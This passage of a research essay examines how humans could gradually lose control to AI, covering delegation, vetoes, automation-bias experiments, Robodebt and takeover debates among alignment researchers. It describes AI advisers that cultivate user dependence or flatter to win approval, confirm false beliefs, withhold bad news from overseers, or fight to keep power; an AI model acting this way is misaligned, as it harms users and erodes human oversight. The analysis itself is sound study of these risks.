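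Relative disempowerment can become absolute when some goods are in fixed supply. Suppose people's income rises from 100 to 300 while the income of the whole economy, including its AI systems, rises from 100 to 30,000. People can buy three times as much of anything whose price stays the same. But if land prices rise in line with total income, land becomes 300 times as expensive, and people can afford only a hundredth as much as before. A law could reserve land for people, but they would need enough influence over the state to keep that law in force.

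Even if people never went short of anything, permanent relative disempowerment would still count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition.

### Can people gain control by delegating?

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. In his view, people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could handle complex problems much better. He thinks delegating decisions could increase people's effective control over their situation and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake.

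Aghion and Tirole's model supports him. With the numbers above, a principal who refuses every proposal she can't judge gets only 0.05B, but one who relies on an agent who nearly always shares her interests gets 0.86B. If they always wanted the same thing, she would get 0.95B, which is almost exactly the outcome she wanted, even though the agent would settle about 90% of the decisions and so have most of the real authority.

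People can control outcomes without making most decisions, or even understanding them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also holds that people can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action, as long as they can challenge decisions and change the objectives and rules.

However, people might not notice when delegation stops working. With the same numbers, the principal still gets more than four times as much with the agent as without him, even when a is 0.2. People who find that life is better with AI have good reason to keep using it, but they can't conclude from this that they are still in control. To judge that, they would have to compare their situation with what a system that shared their aims could have achieved, which perhaps nobody can work out.

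Davidson's argument is strongest when people have good evidence that AI systems are aligned and people can still change course if that evidence is wrong. Delegating gradually would let them look for problems while they can still manage without the systems.

### When is an unused veto real?

Someone who can overrule a system at any time may seem to have lost nothing, even if they never do. In a related point about the state, Davidson expects people with formal power to keep it if AI is aligned.

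Two councils could each approve 1,000 proposals from an AI system and reject none. The first reads proposals carefully and would reject a bad one, so the system has learned to propose only what that council wants. The second can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Only the first has a real veto, even though their records are identical. Aghion and Tirole similarly warn against measuring authority by how often bosses overrule their staff, because staff don't make proposals they expect to be refused.

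They also distinguish a boss who approves things without understanding them from one who chooses not to interfere. The second boss knows that a project isn't ideal but lets it go ahead because it doesn't matter much, and steps in when something important is at stake. That boss might go years without overruling anyone and still be in control.

An unused veto gives its holder real control if the holder would recognise a bad proposal, if refusing would stop it, and if refusing would do less harm than accepting. The harm from refusing can grow without any change in the law. Suppose replacing a bad AI system costs a country 2 billion pounds while its old staff are still there, but 50 billion after they have gone. At first it is worth replacing a system that would do 10 billion pounds of damage, but later it isn't. Aghion and Tirole compare this kind of arrangement to impeachment, which lets lawmakers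 remove a president but is too burdensome to use over every disagreement.

The British monarch has a veto that fails because using it would be too damaging. No law can take effect without royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A king who refused today would understand the bill, but he would cause a constitutional crisis and might lose the throne. In a comment under Davidson's post, Kulveit used the monarchy to question whether formal power would keep translating into real power. He noted that the predecessors of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, once collected money that the king could spend, while the king now has little say in what the agency collects.

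Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and Louis XVI of France was beheaded. British kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power only after that. The commenter argued that the AI equivalent would be systems violently taking over some countries and the others then surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

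The monarchy shows that formal authority can survive for centuries after control is lost, but it is poor evidence that control can be lost without a fight. Kings fought because they could see that someone was taking their power. With proxy drift and no power-seeking AI, there may be no rival to fight and no identifiable moment when power is taken. A quiet loss of control is therefore more plausible than it was for kings, but for the same reason there are few close historical precedents.

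People can test whether a veto is real by slipping a deliberately bad proposal in among the others and seeing whether the council rejects it. This can reveal an ineffective veto, but passing the test shows only that the council can catch the kinds of mistakes people know how to invent. The most dangerous proposals may be wrong in ways nobody has thought of.

### What would make the loss permanent?

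*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and also have no realistic way to get it back. These two conditions can come apart:

| | People could restore their influence | People could not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| People have influence | Reversible delegation | Control lasts only as long as the systems stay aligned |
| People have lost influence | A temporary loss | Permanent disempowerment |

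Handing everything to aligned AI with no way back would put people in the top right cell. They would have lost nothing yet, and might be getting more of what they want than ever. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the systems stop following what people want. Over a century, the chance of at least one such failure is about 63%. If people could regain control in five years each time, they would be without it for about 5% of the time in the long run. If they couldn't regain control, the first failure would be permanent.

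The 1% figure is invented, and very good AI might make the risk much lower or repair itself. But even a low annual risk accumulates over the years if people can never correct a failure, so irreversible delegation requires much stronger evidence of alignment than delegation people can undo.

It is also hard to establish that a loss of influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, since people might regain influence after fifty years without it. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why people have no realistic way to reverse it.

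If AI systems seek power, a loss of human control could be permanent partly because the systems would fight to keep their power. Systems that don't seek power lack this reason to resist, so people are more likely to regain control. A permanent loss would need another cause, such as a lack of people who could run essential services, a state that can prevent protests before they start, or a population that no longer sees anything wrong.

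People who recognised the problem could ask the AI systems to help them regain control, for example by teaching new engineers to run the grid. That might work well if the systems tried to do what people meant. But if the systems had learned only to raise test scores, the new engineers might pass every exam and still be unable to keep the power on.

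## How well do people control systems they are formally in charge of?

People can ignore an AI system's advice, and officials who review a machine's recommendations can usually reject them. Studies of conversations, experiments and government scandals give some idea of how often people do so and what happens when they don't.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could weaken someone's control over their own life, and rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe:

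| Risk | Mild example | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| The user comes to believe something false | Claude doesn't correct a wrong statistic | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| The user leaves personal decisions to Claude | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

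AI models rated the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one count as agreement.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%,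 users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may not tell the assistant.

Users tended to like the risky conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk and those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief both got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values, and these users often expressed regret.

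A company that trains an assistant to win approval could therefore reward it for weakening its users' judgement, which would be a clear case of proxy drift. But this doesn't have to happen. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is used in training assistants to predict which responses people will prefer. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts that invited users to defer. Picking from more responses made harmful ones neither much more nor much less common, so the preference model neither caused nor prevented drift in this test.

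The study can't show how much control people have lost as a society. It covers one product, assesses each conversation separately, and doesn't compare what people did with what they would have done after talking to a friend or reading a horoscope. The share of risky conversations is also a poor measure of the share of important decisions at risk, since one minister's conversation may matter more than a million others. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

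People may also enjoy advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with real incentives in which people chatted with an AI system, chatted with another participant or got no advice before making a decision about helping others. They preferred the AI system's advice, but neither kind changed what they did.

### When the advice is wrong

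Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

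Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with a chatbot. They gave 359 people seven problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People working alone got 46% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

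People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time, but many of them would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The fall from 46% to 32% is therefore a better measure of the harm from the bad advice.

Even trained experts can fail to correct the systems they are formally in charge of. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Half received ChatGPT's diagnoses unchanged, and the others received diagnoses with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The doctors who got the errors scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment, although they were free to ignore the advice.

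In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether people would be more careful if they were paid 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But they still got only 46% of problems right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a problem they had to solve without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. If the feedback mattered most, this remedy would be hard to use against proxy drift, because someone would already have to know the right answer.

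The way an AI explains a diagnosis can make doctors more accurate, or make them more likely to follow its mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with working without AI. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed its first suggestion 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of the other two formats.

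Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI system's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The system was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where its advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

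People seem to do better when they can check an answer faster than they could find it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using debt cases in Los Angeles, where a company can win automatically if the person it sues doesn't respond. They gave some of 66 law students an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to the relevant lines in the court papers. These students were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the others and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some.

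The court had done worse without AI. Its attorneys spent an average of four minutes on each case, which involved about 55 pages of documents and more than a dozen requirements to check. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment, but the court had granted all 92. People can therefore fail to use their authority even when no AI is involved, and comparing AI with perfect human review would make AI look worse than it is.

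Another remedy is to keep people from seeing the AI model's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers to difficult questions adopted the wrong ones more often than not. This didn't happen when they worked on separate parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

The results may also exaggerate what happens at work, where people know the task and care about the outcome. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing familiar tasks, while many of the nine used online workers with little at stake. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had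 prepared the case, so there was no sign that the doctors had copied its conclusions.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though the model scored higher by itself.

Once reviewers approve nearly everything, an organisation may decide that it no longer needs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. Most requests were probably safe, so the figure doesn't show that people had stopped checking. But Anthropic cited habitual approval as one reason it made a mode with less manual review the default on several plans. It reported that this mode did at least as well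 as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, users lost little safety, although they now make fewer of the decisions.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

A government can fail for years to correct a system it has full authority over. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, to identify supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023.

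Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often divided a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars in half a year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if the student had earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless people could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

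Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without a new law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't mention this. The scheme's purpose was to save money, and a false debt counted as a saving until someone overturned it. From 2017, a tribunal rejected some debts based on averaging. The government didn't appeal these rulings or stop the scheme, and the rulings were not published.

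In 2019, two women took the government to court with help from a legal aid organisation. The government then asked its senior legal adviser whether averaging was lawful. It stopped relying on averaging alone that November, about three years after the national launch and five years after the first warning. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

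The Dutch tax authority pursued parents it suspected of childcare benefit fraud. A risk model helped select applications for checks, but officials decided what to do about them. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because a parent had made a small mistake or couldn't prove one payment. The government expected the fraud work to pay for itself, so the amount recovered became a measure of its success.

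The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised it that year to compensate parents. It acted slowly and did not do everything they asked. The highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until 2019. Parents and their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the matter. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020). The government resigned in January 2021.

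Both governments eventually stopped, which is evidence that people can regain control after an automated process goes wrong. But correction was easier here than it might be with advanced AI, because a payslip was enough to disprove a debt based on averaged income, and courts and journalists could understand the case without relying on the department's system. Inquiries can also study only the failures that somebody has discovered, so these two cases don't show how often correction happens.

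### States that don't need their citizens' taxes

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens because of AI to rentier states, which live largely on income from resources such as oil. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government and less power to insist on one.

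But countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also make them less democratic. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), therefore compared each country with itself over much longer periods. They found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some results suggested they became less so.

Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long period hid a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil before then, but governments later took control of it. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980.

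There is therefore better evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power than that it turns democracies into autocracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This is a problem for the analogy, since the worry about AI is partly that citizens of democracies will lose influence they already have. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police officers and officials. AI might replace them as well, so its effect could be larger than oil's.

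### An adviser whose influence grows

Most experiments on automation bias last an hour or two, but people may consult the same AI system for years. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how their reliance might grow. The AI adviser in the model can act only by giving advice, and its only goal is approval.

Let ε be the share of decisions in which a person follows the advice. After each round it changes to

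(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser chooses between two kinds of message. A plain answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message, which might flatter the user or encourage dependence, is slightly less useful and costs the adviser an amount c of approval now. But people who rely on the adviser second-guess it less, so its approval in each round also includes αε, which rises with their reliance.

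Cultivating therefore lowers the adviser's payoff now to raise it later. In Oberman's example, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, α is 1 and reliance never fades. The first cultivating message lowers the payoff by 0.1, then raises it by up to 0.01 in every later round. If the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, the later gains total 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the initial loss. In a session of 16 rounds they total 0.102, so the adviser starts to cultivate.

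If the relationship has no fixed end, the adviser does best to cultivate reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice almost half the time, and then give plain answers. An adviser that values each round at 99% of the one before keeps cultivating reliance until the person follows the advice about 90% of the time. In the example, the person wants to do a difficult but valuable task and the adviser always recommends an easier one, so every increase in reliance is a loss for the person.

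The adviser seeks influence only because influence brings approval. If developers rewarded the adviser only for the quality of each answer, α would be zero and it would never cultivate. It therefore only just fits the premise that no AI system seeks power for its own sake.

The model also explains why a check before release can fail. An inspector might correctly find that users don't yet rely on the adviser, before later conversations lead them to do so. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence would limit how much future control a user could lose, and wiping its memory often enough would remove its incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither measure would undo past harm, and both would make a good adviser less useful.

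These results depend on assumptions that nobody has tested together. The person in the model either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. They can't use the advice to make a better plan of their own, as a driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. The model also has no rival adviser that a dissatisfied user could switch to. It leaves out the loss of skills that people stop using, which could worsen the outcome.

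Some evidence suggests that reliance grows in practice. The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more autonomy. That might be a sensible response to a system that had worked well for them. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied raise a different worry, that users may like dependence-building messages from the start. If so, the adviser loses nothing by encouraging dependence, and short sessions wouldn't remove the incentive.

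### Which of these were failures to act together?

Most of these failures began with one person or institution that didn't check, but collective action sometimes affected whether anyone put them right:

| Case | How it began | Role of collective action |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with wrong advice | One person accepted it | None |
| Oberman's adviser | One person gradually stopped checking | None in the model |
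| Los Angeles debt cases | One court had too little time to check | Defendants rarely responded, so nobody pointed out the defects |
| Robodebt | One government ignored legal warnings | Victims had to challenge their debts separately until lawyers brought cases that affected everyone |
| Dutch childcare benefits | One tax authority treated mistakes as fraud, and courts allowed it | Isolated parents needed lawyers, journalists and politicians to connect their cases |
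| Rentier states | Rulers had income that didn't depend on citizens | Citizens who wanted change had to organise against them |

The people who ran Robodebt had one government, one budget and the legal advice they needed, so they did not face a collective action problem. But a single debt was often too small to justify a court case, and many people who received debt notices paid even though they might have won by suing together.

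The rentier states are different because their rulers may be getting what they want. If so, the outcome reflects a conflict between rulers and citizens, even if the citizens lose partly because they can't organise.

A united humanity would still have individuals who accept bad advice and departments that ignore their lawyers. It might even correct some mistakes more slowly. In Australia and the Netherlands, the pressure to stop came largely from people outside the responsible department who disagreed with it and could take their case to a court, a newspaper or parliament.

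## Would AI systems loyal to their users prevent the loss of control?

People lose little by accepting unchecked advice from a competent adviser who shares their goals. If single-single alignment were solved, every AI system would be loyal to its own user or owner. Several researchers think people would then keep control even if they still coordinated badly.

In a 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt added the condition that alignment must not put developers at much of a disadvantage, because teams that skipped it could then still outcompete teams that didn't. If the disadvantage is small, much of the problem in Christiano's Part I goes away, because a loyal system would warn its owner that the proxy no longer tracked what the owner wanted. The remaining danger is that people with loyal systems could still harm one another or themselves.

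### Letting the machines negotiate

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave the shortest argument in a comment under Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Kosoy granted that systems loyal to different users might face their own collective action problem, but argued that people could ask them to design more cooperative systems. The systems would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

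The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why a small chance might be enough. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if neither does. Suppose a state's AI can adopt a rule to hold back if the other side has adopted the same rule and to go ahead otherwise, and the other side can inspect this rule. The state still gets 1 against a rival that always goes ahead, but it gets 3 instead of 1 against a rival with the same rule. If p is the chance of meeting a rival with the same rule, adopting it gains 2p on average, which is positive however small p is. If proving to the other side that the rule is real lowers the state's payoff by 0.1, the rule is worth adopting when p is above 5%.

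Inspection is the difficult part, since a state could show inspectors one program and run another. The rule also assumes there is only one way to cooperate. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that cooperation usually leaves the parties with gains to divide and no clearly correct way to divide them. Two negotiators, each loyal to their own side, may both hold out for more. Kosoy thought it plausible that cooperation reduces to single-single alignment, but said the question needed more research.

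### A few governments with truthful advisers

Shulman's argument depends on a weaker assumption, that a government's AI doesn't blatantly lie to it about an approaching catastrophe. In 2021 he pointed out that the United States, its allies and China had a large share of the world economy, and that such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He expected their leaders to act if advisers told them that unregulated AI would kill everyone, including them.

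A government's AI would help it detect and suppress an AI company that tried to overthrow it. Internationally, there are few enough great powers to make a bargain feasible, and they are rich enough to accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman compared such a bargain to avoiding nuclear war and contrasted it with climate policy, where a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. Leaders have a strong selfish reason to accept the alignment tax if doing so prevents their own deaths.

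Under this argument, coordination would still be necessary, but loyal AI would make it easier, with few parties and good information. Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone stopped them. He also thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, but probably wouldn't. Even so, he expected reasonably effective alignment to eliminate "a supermajority of the risk".

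Another participant offered a counterexample based on Critch's story of automatic retaliation. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but less competent at this task than anyone realises. The systems advise the governments' leaders, in good faith, that hair-trigger threats are the safest strategy. A false alarm sets off a war that moves too fast for people to stop, even though nobody has lied or knowingly taken a huge risk.

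Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, since an AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal should also be able to forecast this danger. The participant replied that leaders might see a system do well at many other tasks and wrongly assume it was good at this one too. I find that reply fairly convincing for a war that starts in minutes, but a slow loss of control would give people more chances to compare a system's forecasts with what happened.

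In reply to Shulman, Critch estimated a probability of at least 10% for a race to the bottom that ends in extinction, and at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments had begun to press for regulation. Critch published his post on 31 March 2021, so the estimates are old. He also didn't assume that anyone had solved alignment, so Shulman could accept the 10% and still think that loyal AI would remove most of that risk.

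### Asking whether you are losing power

Greenblatt expects owners and officials to ask AI systems what would happen under various ways of running their organisations. He expects them to reject any option under which people would lose all power, because they want to keep their own. He told Krueger that his argument "isn't about coordination", and it relies on neither negotiation nor treaties.

Suppose the directors of a bank are about to let its AI manager appoint its own auditors. Each director asks an honest AI about the plan and learns that within five years the board could no longer dismiss the manager. Each votes against the plan to protect their own position. They don't need an agreement with any other bank, or even much trust in one another.

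Krueger thought competition would defeat this, because an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to think won't survive once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds. Leaders who refuse to hand over decisions would be replaced by leaders who hand over more and more while still feeling powerful. Greenblatt replied that he wasn't asking people to make the decisions. The bank's AI manager could run everything at full speed, as long as the directors had first checked whether they would still be able to dismiss it and collect the profits.

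He also argued that corruption, coercion and failed cooperation mostly waste resources or move power from some people to others, and he saw no reason why they would take power away from people altogether. He granted that power might become extremely unequal and that competition might destroy most of the natural world, though he expected people to survive. His claim is therefore that some humans would keep power, which is much weaker than the claim that most would.

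Self-interest may also fail if people don't care enough about the distant future. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined leaders who accept a deal that gives them a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI can do whatever it likes with everything they own. These leaders asked the right question and accepted even though they were told the truth. Each such deal also puts pressure on leaders who do care about the distant future, because they have to stay powerful in the meantime to have any say in it.

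### Copying whatever works

Greenblatt's confidence rests partly on an idea that Christiano borrowed from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts a player. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't show which moves are good.

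*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applied this to influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want. For instance, if the best way to gain power is to build solar farms in the desert, people with 99% of the world's resources and equally good AI can build 99% of the solar farms without having to agree on what the electricity is for.

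Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in other arguments, and he described several ways it could fail. One is that people want things besides influence. If an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining influence, while humans have 99% and spend a tenth of it that way, the AI accounts for 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the spending on influence. A system that cares only about the future might also expand more ruthlessly. Christiano thought that caring more about the long term would give such systems a one-time advantage, and that the majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savers.

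In the comments, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This could happen even if alignment were solved, because some people might not use the solution.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, argued there that people make mistakes about how to get what they want, and that a loyal AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than a rival that doesn't have to. He added that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that if a user said "start a car company", a loyal AI would take the real wish to be closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", and would work out how to do that.

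Dai suspected that Christiano was using a narrow idea of what users want to argue that the AI would be safe, and a broad one to argue that it could compete. Christiano denied that this hid an important problem. But the broad goals that help an AI compete do seem harder for users to check. A user can easily check whether the AI arranged a meeting on Tuesday, but has to trust its judgement of what counts as flexible influence. Copying can therefore preserve people's power while leaving them less able to tell whether they still have it.

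It also gives little protection against weapons that favour the attacker. An engineered disease can kill people but not machines, so people can't respond in kind. Greenblatt thought that none of the problems raised as objections to strategy-stealing would be existential once everyone had a vastly superhuman, loyal AI and protection against such weapons. He was optimistic that this protection would be in place only a year or two after AI reached that level. Kosoy suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start on unaligned ones.

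### Advice that people don't want

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was torn. He was inclined to agree with Greenblatt that if an AI tells someone that something bad is coming, they will ask what they can do about it. But he also proposed a more pessimistic "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people doesn't create wisdom out of nothing.

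Someone might prefer not to cause trouble, to keep a cherished belief, or to avoid thinking hard about a painful subject. An AI that respects these preferences is following its user's wishes, even if the user ends up unhappy or dead. So Byrnes objected to Christiano's habit of treating a terrible outcome as proof of misalignment. No system can satisfy preferences that contradict one another. For example, a director may want to keep control of a company but never hear bad news about it. An AI that withholds the bad news may make it impossible for the director to keep control.

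The director may not have a settled preference before hearing from the AI. If a plan would both raise profits and weaken the board, the AI can influence what the director wants by emphasizing one effect over the other.

Developers could build an AI that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. But Byrnes pointed out that the wisdom would then come from the developers, and people who aren't yet wise would still decide whether to build and use the system. The AI would also change its users on purpose, so they would no longer fully control it, and the developers would have to get it right the first time. Byrnes could think of answers to each worry, including that the people who build the most powerful AI might be unusually wise, but he wasn't sure he believed them.

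A commenter replied with a version of strategy-stealing, arguing that people who ignore good advice will lose influence while those who take it will keep theirs. If only 1% of people listen, humanity might lose 99% of its influence, but that would be a one-time loss and it would keep the rest. Byrnes answered that some problems need almost everyone to listen. For example, if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty and the other half think that's stupid, the race will continue.

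The two replies concern different outcomes. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 90% chance of taking good advice. At least one will almost certainly take it, which may be enough for some humans to keep power. The chance that all ten will is only about 35%, so a treaty that needs every signature will probably fail. Loyal advisers could therefore protect human power in some form and still leave people unable to stop a destructive race.

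### Whose adviser is it?

Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AI systems for advice, and Kulveit asked who "we" were. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI systems, and single-single alignment has no obvious meaning when the owner is an organisation whose interests differ from those of everyone in it.

Kulveit thinks this is already true of organisations without AI. In his view, prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and receive money, status and some power in return. They mostly do this without noticing, and sincerely believe they are doing what seems best.

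He imagined someone asking a helpful and honest AI whether people were losing power. The AI politely answers that they are, and that preventing it would take a massive reform of the government. It can't advise on how to destabilise a government, because that would be illegal and systems loyal to the government are watching, so it offers mental health advice instead. The AI tells the truth, but it serves its owner rather than the person asking.

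Kulveit argued that government AI poses a dilemma. If it serves the state as a whole, officials may end up with no real power, approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee losing power and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

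One of Kulveit's co-authors described an alternative in which a government's AI gets mixed instructions, because some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first. Factions then compete to edit the instructions. The AI ends up favouring the growth of one power structure, and everyone else permanently loses influence. Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to an arbitrary target like this could cause an existential catastrophe. He and Kulveit's group therefore disagree less about what AI loyal to an institution would do than about whether the people in charge would allow it.

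Giving everyone a personal AI representative would avoid part of this problem. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit hopes this would help, and prefers it to a world in which only companies and states are well represented. But he thinks economic solutions like this ignore where people's preferences come from. A representative that faithfully pursues what its user wants offers little protection if someone else has shaped those wants. He gives the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence what a billionaire thinks.

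Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that people already produce clickbait for money. The shareholders of a company that sells clickbait might each dislike its effect on public debate and still want the profits, which is an ordinary collective action problem.

### Where would the power go?

If companies are making enormous profits and no AI is seeking the money for itself, some human should be receiving it. Many critics therefore expect a few humans to rule over the rest. Davidson, for example, guessed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this was far more likely than all humans losing power to aligned AI.

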